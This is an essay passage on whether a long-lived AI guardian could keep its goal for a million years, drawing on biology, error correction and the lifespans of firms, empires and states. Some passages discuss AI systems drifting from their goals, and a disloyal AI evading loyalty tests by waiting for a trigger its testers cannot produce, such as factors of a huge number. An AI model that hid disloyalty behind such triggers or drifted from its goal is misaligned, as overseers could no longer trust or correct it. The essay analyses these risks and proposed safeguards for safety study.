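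- The failures would have to happen quickly enough. If cheating copies can take over a guardian in 1,400 years, replacing a failed guardian once every 10,000 years is too slow to stop them.
- Selection favours guardians that keep and expand their territory. Protecting people might help with that, but so might conquering a neighbour.

Designers could try to make the goal essential to survival, as the genetic code is for a cell. For example, a guardian's copies might receive power and new hardware only after passing a test of whether they still have the goal. This artificial selection would favour any copy that passed, so it would preserve the goal only if no copy could pass without having it.

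### A cancer that has outlived its dog by thousands of years

Canine transmissible venereal tumour is a cell lineage that has lasted for thousands of years after losing its original function. It is a cancer that began in a single dog, and its living cells have passed from dog to dog ever since, mainly during mating. *Somatic evolution and global expansion of an ancient transmissible cancer lineage* (Baez-Ortega et al., 2019) compared 546 of these tumours and estimated that the cancer arose between 4,000 and 8,500 years ago.

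The tumour's founding cell was part of a dog's body and helped keep the dog alive. If that dog lived for ten years, the cell line that stopped cooperating has already lasted at least 400 times as long as the body cells that kept cooperating. An earlier genome study by Murchison and colleagues (2014) found that the tumour had about 1.9 million mutations and had lost 646 genes entirely, so DNA damage need not end a cell line quickly.

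Baez-Ortega and colleagues could detect selection against harmful mutations only in essential genes, the ones the cancer cells themselves need. This is purifying selection, working as it does in the germline, but here it preserves a parasite. The cancer line still needs to divide and avoid its host's immune system, but it doesn't need to develop into a dog.

A guardian's copies could change in a similar way. Copies without working power supplies, repair systems and defences would fail, so these might stay in excellent condition while the instruction to protect people changed or disappeared. Anyone who measured success by the number of guardians still running would then count failed guardians as successes. Comparing the copies with a stored original would reveal the change if the comparison included that instruction.

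### Defences that are rarely used

Selection preserves a function only while organisms use it often enough for its loss to matter. Marshall, Raff and Raff (1994), in *Dollo's law and the death and resurrection of genes*, estimated how long a gene could stay switched off and still work if switched on again. They found a significant chance that it would work after 0.5 to 6 million years, but practically none after more than ten million years unless another use kept it under selection.

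A rough calculation with the human mutation rate gives a similar timescale. A gene with 1,000 coding bases gains about one change every two million years. If 30% of changes would disable it, half of all such genes would stop working within about 4.6 million years. A defence that needed 20 of these genes would fail when any one of them did, so half of such defences would fail within 230,000 years.

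This matters for a guardian because some of its defences would almost never be needed. The largest asteroid impacts are many millions of years apart on average, so a system for deflecting them might stand idle for longer than an unused gene can be expected to survive. Good storage could preserve the system's software for that long, but the rockets, factories and sensors would decay. The software might also become incompatible with the machines it was supposed to run.

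Competition would make the problem worse. A guardian that scrapped its asteroid defences would save resources every year and, on average, suffer no consequences for millions of years. In a population of guardians competing for resources, those that neglected rare dangers could take over long before the next large impact. A single dominant guardian would at least avoid this pressure.

Regular drills are the natural remedy, because they test an unused defence more often than the danger does. Suppose a hidden fault disables the asteroid system once in a thousand years on average. Fully testing the system and making any necessary repairs every century leaves it out of action about 5% of the time, and doing so every year reduces this to about 0.05%. Without tests, the system will almost certainly have failed long before the first large asteroid arrives.

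Drills work less well for testing loyalty. *AGI and Lock-in* recommends simulating crises more often than ordinary situations, since an AI system's behaviour in a crisis matters most. But testers can't simulate everything, and a disloyal system could wait for a signal that it can recognise but they can't produce, such as the factors of an extremely large number. The paper proposes supervising any system that meets such an input and developing tools to read its internal computations. It is uncertain whether such tools will be good enough, though according to the paper, an institution willing to pay for them could probably develop largely transparent AI systems.

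Giving a defence a second use can also keep it working, as it does for genes. For example, the telescopes and rockets for asteroid defence could be used daily for navigation and transport. This protects only the parts needed for both uses, so the rest would still need drills.

### Digital error correction

The clearest advantage digital systems have over living things is that they store information more accurately. The simplest way to correct errors is to keep several copies of the data, compare them regularly and change any that differ to match the majority.

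Suppose that each bit in each copy has a one in a million chance of flipping per year. If there are three copies, the majority is wrong only when at least two have the same bit flipped, which has a probability of about

3 × (1/1,000,000)² = 3 in a trillion

A gigabyte has 8 billion bits. If a machine compares and corrects the copies once a year, the expected results are as follows:

| Copies | Chance per year that the majority is wrong about a given bit | Wrong bits after a million years |
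|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a million | 3.5 billion |
| 3 | 3 in a trillion | 24,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 10^17 | 0.08 |
| 7 | 3.5 in 10^23 | 0.0000003 |

The same gigabyte, carried as unprotected DNA down a human line of descent, gains about two million changes over a million years. The digital medium in this example is far less reliable as a single uncorrected copy, with about 8,000 errors after a year compared with two in the DNA. But with just three copies, it is about 80 times more accurate than the DNA over the million years.

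Errors have to be corrected regularly. If nobody compared the three copies for a million years, about 43% of the bits in each would be wrong, and taking the majority would still leave 40% wrong. The majority is reliable only if errors are rare at each comparison, so error correction is another form of prompt replacement.

Cells use some of the same methods, but they have less to compare. The two strands of a DNA molecule carry matching information, so a cell can use one to repair the other. When the strands disagree soon after copying, the cell usually has to work out which is the original. If it misses the error and copies the DNA again, one of the new molecules has the wrong letter on both strands, and nothing marks it as a mistake. People also have two versions of most chromosomes, but these come from different parents and differ in many places that aren't errors. Once an error escapes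 repair, selection among organisms is the main protection, and the error threshold limits how much information selection can preserve. A digital archive can avoid this limit because it corrects faulty copies instead of relying on some perfect ones to survive.

Keeping many full copies is an inefficient way to correct errors. According to the noisy channel theorem from information theory, a long enough message can be stored with an arbitrarily small chance of error using a constant multiple of the original storage. *AGI and Lock-in* says that the best modern codes come close to the theoretical limit.

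Errors in computation are harder to control, because one mistake can affect every later step. The paper describes a simple solution, which is to divide the computation into parts, run each part on several machines and pass on the most common answer. The hardware needed for each operation then grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations. A computation with a billion operations needs about 1.5 times as much hardware per operation as one with a million.

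These methods assume that the data take discrete values, as bits do, and that errors are reasonably independent. The first assumption holds for nearly all AI systems today. The second is reasonable for small hardware faults but false for larger accidents. If a meteor hits a computer, no error-correcting code stored only on that computer can recover the data. Storing the data in several places protects against this, as long as no accident reaches all of them.

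*Imperfect Persistence of Metabolically Active Engines* is more pessimistic. It conjectures that every active system creates some minimum amount of decay, which rises with its size, complexity and activity. On this view, error correction can help "only so much", and life has lasted by discarding bodies and rebuilding them from a small, inactive blueprint. The essay claims that no large, active organism could live for more than a few hundred years without this workaround. A bristlecone pine that lives for almost 5,000 years looks like a counterexample, though its active cells are much younger than the tree. The essay gives no figure for the minimum decay, so its conjecture can't rule out a system that lasts a million years.

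The essay's account of life nevertheless fits the proposal in *AGI and Lock-in* quite well. A guardian's stored minds would be its inactive blueprint, which it could correct directly. Living things can do this only to a limited extent.

### Goal drift through learning

The paper concedes that accurate storage doesn't guarantee a stable goal. Error correction ensures a system runs its program correctly, but a learning program is supposed to change in response to what it encounters. A system could therefore learn something, process it without error and end up with a different goal.

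This would be less of a worry if an AI system kept its goal in a separate file that learning never touched. People's values seem instead to be spread across many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, and *AGI and Lock-in* allows that AI systems' values may be too. Even a separate file might not be enough, because a goal refers to other concepts, which learning could still change. An instruction to protect humanity depends on what the system counts as human and as protection. If the system came to count digital copies of people as human, it might let biological people die out while still following the exact wording of its original instruction.

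Some changes of this kind would be reasonable responses to new facts, so operators need a way to distinguish them from drift. The paper suggests three warning signs:

- The system wants something that plainly contradicts the goal as originally stated.
- A version that has learned less hears a fair summary of the system's reasoning and concludes that it has broken a rule that was never meant to be broken.
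- The system's verdict depends on something that it agrees should be irrelevant, such as the order in which it heard the arguments.

The second sign is useful because the operators can restore the earlier, less experienced version, whereas a human institution can't consult its founders as they were on the first day. But if nobody can summarize a new situation accurately in terms the earlier version understands, that version may reject a sensible decision or approve a bad one.

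Resets limit how far any one system can drift, but some work requires long experience. Suppose a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of drifting for each year that it keeps learning. If operators reset it every day, the chance that it drifts between resets is about 1 in 365,000. If it runs for 50 years without a reset, because a project needs that much accumulated knowledge, the chance is about 5%. In the paper's plan, the less experienced copies that supervise a long-running system wouldn't have to follow every detail, as long as they could recognise a catastrophic action.

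Majority voting can remove drift that happens at random. If each of five systems has an independent 1% chance of misjudging a question, the chance that at least three do is about 1 in 100,000. But if there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that the question contains an argument that misleads them all, the total risk rises to about 1 in 1,000, and adding voters hardly reduces it. Systems that begin as copies of the same mind are especially likely to be convinced by the same bad argument. Briefing them differently, as the paper proposes, should make their mistakes less similar, but nobody knows by how much.

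If some argument kept causing trouble, the institution could refuse to consider it. At the extreme, this leads to complete stagnation, which the paper accepts as one way to last for millions of years. That might suit an institution whose only aim is to preserve a fixed set of rules. A guardian also has to recognise dangers that its designers never imagined, some of which could come from nature even in a stagnant society. It becomes more likely to miss one as it restricts what it allows itself to learn.

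## Living systems or institutions as the better model

Hydra, pines and germ cells have no assigned goal, so their records can't show how often such a goal gets lost. People set up firms and states for a purpose, and rivals try to beat them or take them over. In those respects, firms and states resemble a guardian more than any living thing does. Researchers have also measured how long they last, with the same survival analysis methods biologists use.

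### How long firms, empires and states last

The largest of these studies, *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015), followed more than 25,000 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. It counted a company as born when it first reported sales and as dead when it stopped reporting them. A company's chance of dying in a given year hardly depended on its age, and about half of the companies were gone within ten years. Estimates of this half-life range from 7 to 12 years, depending mainly on how the method treats companies still alive in 2009. British companies lasted about as long. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Corporate Darwinism* (2021), only 19 out of 1,513 survived for 70 years from 1948, which implies a half-life of about 11 years if the risk was constant.

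Some companies last far longer than a constant risk would allow. Daepp and colleagues use a rate of about 10% a year for a rough projection, which gives a company about a one in 500 million chance of reaching 200 years. Yet Kongo Gumi, a Japanese company founded in 578, lasted until 2006. The odds against that at 10% a year are about 10^62 to 1, so a few companies must face a much lower risk than the rest. Sixty years of stock market data can't show how many.

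Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, found that an empire's risk of collapse doesn't depend on its age either. The 41 empires he studied lasted 220 years on average, according to Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution*. Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the test on 168 empires and found the same pattern, with an average of 298 years. With that many empires, luck alone would produce one that lasted about 1,700 years, and the two longest in his data, Elam and the Pandyan dynasty, lasted around 2,000. He also estimated each empire's size over time by counting the modern countries it covered. Empires that lasted less than three centuries typically ended at their largest, so their size gave no warning of collapse.

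States may be different. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, found that a premodern state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) contrasts this with people, whose risk of dying doubles every six or seven years. Scheffer and colleagues used a list of 324 states called MOROS and checked the result on 291 societies in another database, Seshat, though the check isn't fully independent because Seshat was one of the sources for MOROS.

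The two groups of researchers may disagree partly because they count different things as an ending. In *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024), an ending can be a complete collapse, a change of political form or a coup that replaces one ruling family with another. Rome's change from republic to empire can count as an ending, for example, while Ciliberti treats the Roman and Byzantine Empires as one continuous entity. A mixture of frail and sturdy empires could also hide ageing, as it can in animals and trees.

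This disagreement hardly matters for a guardian. Two centuries are 0.02% of a million years, so nearly all of the danger comes after the risk levels off and depends on how high the risk is by then. The last column of the table compares each hazard with a guardian's allowance of 1.05 in 10 million per year.

| Unit | Typical duration | Risk of ending as it gets older | How many times too high |
|---|---|---|---|
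| Listed company | Half gone in about 10 years | Roughly constant | 660,000 |
| Laboratory hydra | 167 years on average, leaving out accidents | Constant for the eight years observed | 57,000 |
| Premodern state | About 200 years on average | Rises for two centuries, then levels off | 47,000 |
| Empire | 220 to 298 years on average | Constant | 32,000 to 43,000 |
| Mammal species | About a million years on average | Usually constant | 9.5 |

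Constant risk is common among both living things and institutions, so it doesn't distinguish them. Duration doesn't either when the comparison is with a single organism, since an average empire outlasts an average laboratory hydra. Life lasts far longer only in larger units, such as species and lineages, and it is fairer to compare those with a whole class of institutions, such as states. Kemp's list of states begins around 3100 BCE, and there have been states somewhere ever since, although nearly all of the early ones are gone.

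### The case for living systems

One argument for the biological model is that living things repair themselves routinely. A hydra replaces its cells whether or not anything has gone wrong. A firm or state gets repaired only if the people in it notice a problem and want to fix it, and as *AGI and Lock-in* points out, most people also care about their own survival and status. An AI-run guardian could make replacement automatic, as it is in a hydra.

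The other main argument is that institutions have ended for reasons that might not apply to AI. *AGI and Lock-in* discusses four:

- **Outside intervention.** Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a world war after 12 years. Japan had almost completely given up guns when an American fleet arrived in 1853, and its government then rearmed. A world government would have no foreign powers to fear.
- **Ageing and succession.** The economist Bryan Caplan argues that changes of leader were by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. AI systems don't have to die or hand over power.
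- **New technology.** Farming brought people together in larger groups and favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Such shifts would stop once people had invented every major technology. Before then, a dominant power with loyal AI systems could probably keep any weaker group from using a new technology to overtake it.
- **Rebellion.** Many coups succeed because soldiers or police join in or stand aside, and loyal AI systems would do neither. An uprising against loyal forces would fail if the institution was strong enough.

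These replies rest on only two assumptions: that the institution is far stronger than anyone else and that its AI systems stay loyal. If the systems became disloyal, coups and changes of policy between generations of systems would become possible again. The replies to the four causes are therefore less independent, and so less reassuring, than they seem.

Ageing may also matter less than the others. *AGI and Lock-in* mentions an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. *Here today, gone tomorrow*, a study by Haywood and two colleagues, found that the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 CE ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of ten years. If old age had ended most reigns, that rate would have risen the longer an emperor ruled.

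*AGI and Lock-in* claims only that past instability is weak evidence about the future, not that its list of causes is complete. That is fair, but a guardian needs protection from far more than the main causes. If the four causes account for 99% of the hazard that empires faced, and AI removes all four, a guardian facing the remaining 1% would still last only about 30,000 years on average. Its chance of lasting a million years would be about 3 in 10^15. To reach the target, AI would have to remove all but one part in 32,000 of the hazard, including causes that nobody has thought of.

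### The case for institutions

The best reason to prefer institutions as a model is that they can lose sight of an assigned purpose, which is the failure that matters most for a guardian. A charter or constitution states an institution's purpose, so people can compare its conduct with it. Life's four-billion-year history has no examples of an assigned goal being kept or lost.

Studies of institutions also count some failures that studies of living things would miss. About 45% of the company deaths that Daepp and colleagues recorded were mergers or acquisitions, and under 10% were bankruptcies or liquidations. After a takeover, the staff and factories may carry on under new owners with other plans. A captured guardian would likewise have failed even if its machines worked perfectly for its captor, although a biologist would call an animal alive if its body still worked.

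Intelligent opponents make capture more likely. The beetles that kill bristlecone pines can't study a tree's defences and plan a way around them, whereas people who want to control a guardian could spend decades looking for a weakness. They might also prefer to keep the guardian intact so that they could use its surveillance and weapons. Parasites do sometimes take over a host's body, but they find new methods by trial and error over many generations.

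Having no strong rivals may not be enough to make a state last, either. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* describes a simulation of states in the Old World. About 30% of them ended in internal crises, which came when the population grew too large for the number of elite positions. Other states annexed the rest. Large states had fewer rivals able to invade them, yet all of the largest ones collapsed from within. If internal crises account for 30% of an empire's risk of ending, removing every foreign threat would make its average life only 3.3 times as long, raising Ciliberti's average of 298 years to about 1,000.

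A guardian's designers could avoid that crisis, because they would decide how many AI systems to run and what goals to give each one. The simulation is better evidence for the general point that dominance protects against outsiders but not against internal failures.

The longest-lasting institutions may also be a poor guide to keeping a goal. A co-author of the study of states told the University of Exeter that some past societies survived crises and lived much longer, "but they had to reinvent themselves in the process". That is good news for people who want their society to continue in some form, but it is good news for a guardian only if its purpose survives the reinvention.

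### Hanson's account of decay

In *Will World Government Rot?*, the economist Robin Hanson groups whole biospheres with industries that have many competing firms, because both tend to accumulate innovations and grow. He groups organisms with firms, empires, legal systems and large pieces of software, all of which tend to decay. He summarizes the distinction as "Life grows, but living things die" in a shorter post, *What Makes Stuff Rot?*

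By decay, or rot, Hanson means that a system gets harder to change in useful ways. He explains how this happens in Minds Almost Meeting's *Rot*, a podcast conversation with the philosopher Agnes Callard. His best example is software, which he worked on for nine years:

1. Programmers build a system out of modules, which they can change separately.
2. New hardware, new customers or new features call for matching changes in several modules at once.
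3. Those modules now depend on one another, so changing one means changing the others.
4. Each change costs more than the last, until the owners scrap the program and start again.

Programmers can delay this by refactoring, which means simplifying a program's structure while keeping most of its code. Legal codes can be refactored too. The Roman emperor Justinian had a tangled one simplified, and Napoleon later adapted the result.

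The software example counts against the idea that perfect storage makes a guardian durable. A program can rot in Hanson's sense even when every bit is correct, because error correction preserves the awkward connections between modules along with the modules themselves.

This kind of decay need not show up in death rates. Hanson cites Daepp and colleagues' finding that a firm's risk of death doesn't depend on its age, but he still counts firms as decaying because older ones grow more slowly. He later added the study of premodern states to his post as further evidence, though it only partly supports him. If states kept getting more rigid, their risk of ending should keep rising, but it levels off after two centuries. This may be because the frail states have already ended by then.

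A better test would measure decay directly, for example by how long a system takes to recover from a setback. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) reports that the Pueblo societies of the American Southwest had crises around 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, and recovered more slowly each time. Marten Scheffer, who led the study of states, says in Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023) that such examples are not irrefutable evidence, and that most premodern states left no such data. A guardian's operators could easily collect recovery data by timing repairs after small faults.

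Hanson worries mainly about global institutions. A firm that decays loses its customers to younger firms, but a world government has no competitors. If it also suppresses internal dissent, it may last a very long time while getting worse at its job. He compares this to armies, which often fight badly after a long peace because nothing has tested them. A single dominant guardian would also lack competitors, so it could decay in the same way.

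### Hydra and the germline as tests

Hanson's list implies that hydra, as organisms, should decay, but they showed no sign of it in eight years. His explanation fits them better, because a hydra keeps rebuilding the same simple body without adding new parts that depend on the old ones, and its surroundings in the laboratory hardly change. Hanson's example of software with the same advantages is code for calculating with matrices (grids of numbers), which can still work decades later because mathematicians don't change what a matrix is.

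So a simple system with an unchanging task may escape rot. This helps with parts of a guardian, such as its storage and error correction, but less with the guardian as a whole, which has to learn about new dangers and find ways to deal with them.

The germline is a harder test because it has adapted to new conditions for about four billion years, which ought to have left it very rigid. Hanson's account of species suggests an answer. He imagines a generalist beetle that moves to a desert, where its descendants adapt and do better than it did, but would do worse than it in a jungle. Most such specialised species eventually die out without producing new ones, so later life descends mainly from the few that stayed flexible. On this view, the germline lasted because it was one of a vast number of competing lines, nearly all of which died out.

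This may well be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because it can attribute a line's extinction to the decay of one competitor and its survival to the competition around it. Hanson leaves open why some systems rot and others renew themselves, though he suggests that keeping a system simple and modular might help.

Even if Hanson's distinction is right, the systems on the better side of it are an awkward model for a guardian. Biospheres and open industries renew themselves by replacing their members, and nobody expects an industry to make the same product forever. Like selection among guardians, this kind of renewal wouldn't by itself protect a goal.

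### Replies to Hanson

Callard objects that universities are among the oldest institutions, and that government agencies seem immune to rot because hardly anyone abolishes them. Hanson replies that they may be decaying but surviving because they face little competition. Callard compares such an agency to a stuffed lion. But she finds it hard to judge whether the US Centers for Disease Control handled the pandemic badly, because there was no second agency to compare it with. People living under a single guardian would have the same difficulty judging it.

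She also asks why rot would start when it did. Universities had existed for centuries before their bureaucracy began to grow quickly, around 1970 by her estimate. That looks more like a response to some outside change than like natural ageing. Hanson attributes the growth to universities taking on more services and more rules about fairness and oversight, all of which had to be consistent with one another. If so, rot depends on how much an institution tries to do, and a guardian with a narrow job should rot less.

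She also asks why people can't just refactor again. Hanson says they can, but that it works less well each time. He gives no figures. A guardian could go further and restart from its stored original, which would remove all the tangled connections at once. But that would also remove whatever the guardian had learned since, so a restart after 10,000 years would leave people with a guardian designed for a world that no longer existed.

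Callard's most radical suggestion is to stop changing. Hanson answers that a society that does so will eventually lose to outsiders who keep changing. A guardian that controls the whole Earth would have no outsiders except aliens or people who had left for space, so this objection is weaker for it than for a firm or a country. Callard also doubts that stopping would be so bad if people had peace and a culture they valued.

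Two readers of Hanson's posts disagree with him in other ways. One argues that centralised systems go wrong when they control their parts so tightly that the parts all fail together. If the parts can act independently, the survivors can take over the work of those that fail. This reader would have a world government deal with planet-wide threats, guarantee human rights and leave nearly everything else alone. That is close to the unobtrusive machine Bostrom imagined. The other reader doubts that human civilisation belongs on the healthy side of Hanson's line, because it has grown by harming the ecosystems it depends on.

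### Three imagined guardians

The choice between models becomes easier for a specific design and a specific kind of failure. Imagine three guardians. The first is a single machine that repairs itself. The second is a line of successors, in which each guardian builds the next one and hands over to it. The third is a population of rival copies, each of which protects one region and competes with its neighbours for resources. This table gives the closest record for each kind of failure:

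| Guardian | Wear and accidents | Loss of purpose | Capture by opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One self-repairing machine | Hydra, bristlecone pines | Old software, long-lived agencies | Dictatorships |
| Line of successors | The germline | Changes of leader in the Soviet Union and China | Coups and changes of dynasty |
| Population of rival copies | Species, life as a whole | Open industries | Company takeovers, annexed states |

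For wear and accidents, the living cases are the better guide to all three. Like a hydra, the self-repairing machine could repair its own wear as fast as it occurred, but one accident could still destroy it, and an opponent would have only one target to capture. The machine would also have to keep modifying itself to deal with new dangers, and the history of software is more relevant to that than the hydra is.

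A line of successors can outlive any one machine, but the goal can be lost at each handover. If every guardian serves for a century, a million years takes 10,000 handovers. For a 90% chance that all of them succeed, each can have at most about a 1 in 95,000 chance of failure. No human institution has come close to that. The Chinese throne lasted for more than 2,100 years, but one study that Kemp cites counted 22 dynasties over that time. A new family therefore took power about once a century, though this average is rough because some dynasties overlapped. The throne could count as one of the most durable institutions in history even though the families that held it repeatedly lost power.

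Unlike an emperor, a guardian could compare its successor with a stored original before giving up control. That should make failed handovers much rarer, but we can't estimate how much rarer from the germline or the Chinese throne.

A population of rival guardians looks safest from a biological point of view, since species and ecosystems survive the loss of most of their members. But the institutional record suggests that the rivals might absorb one another. In the simulation of Old World states, about 70% ended when a neighbour annexed them. If 100 regional guardians each had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of absorbing another, and nobody founded new ones, only one would be left after about 42,000 years on average, with no rivals to replace it if it failed.

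Nature and open markets avoid this because new species and new firms keep appearing. People could likewise keep founding new guardians, but they would risk giving each one the wrong goal.
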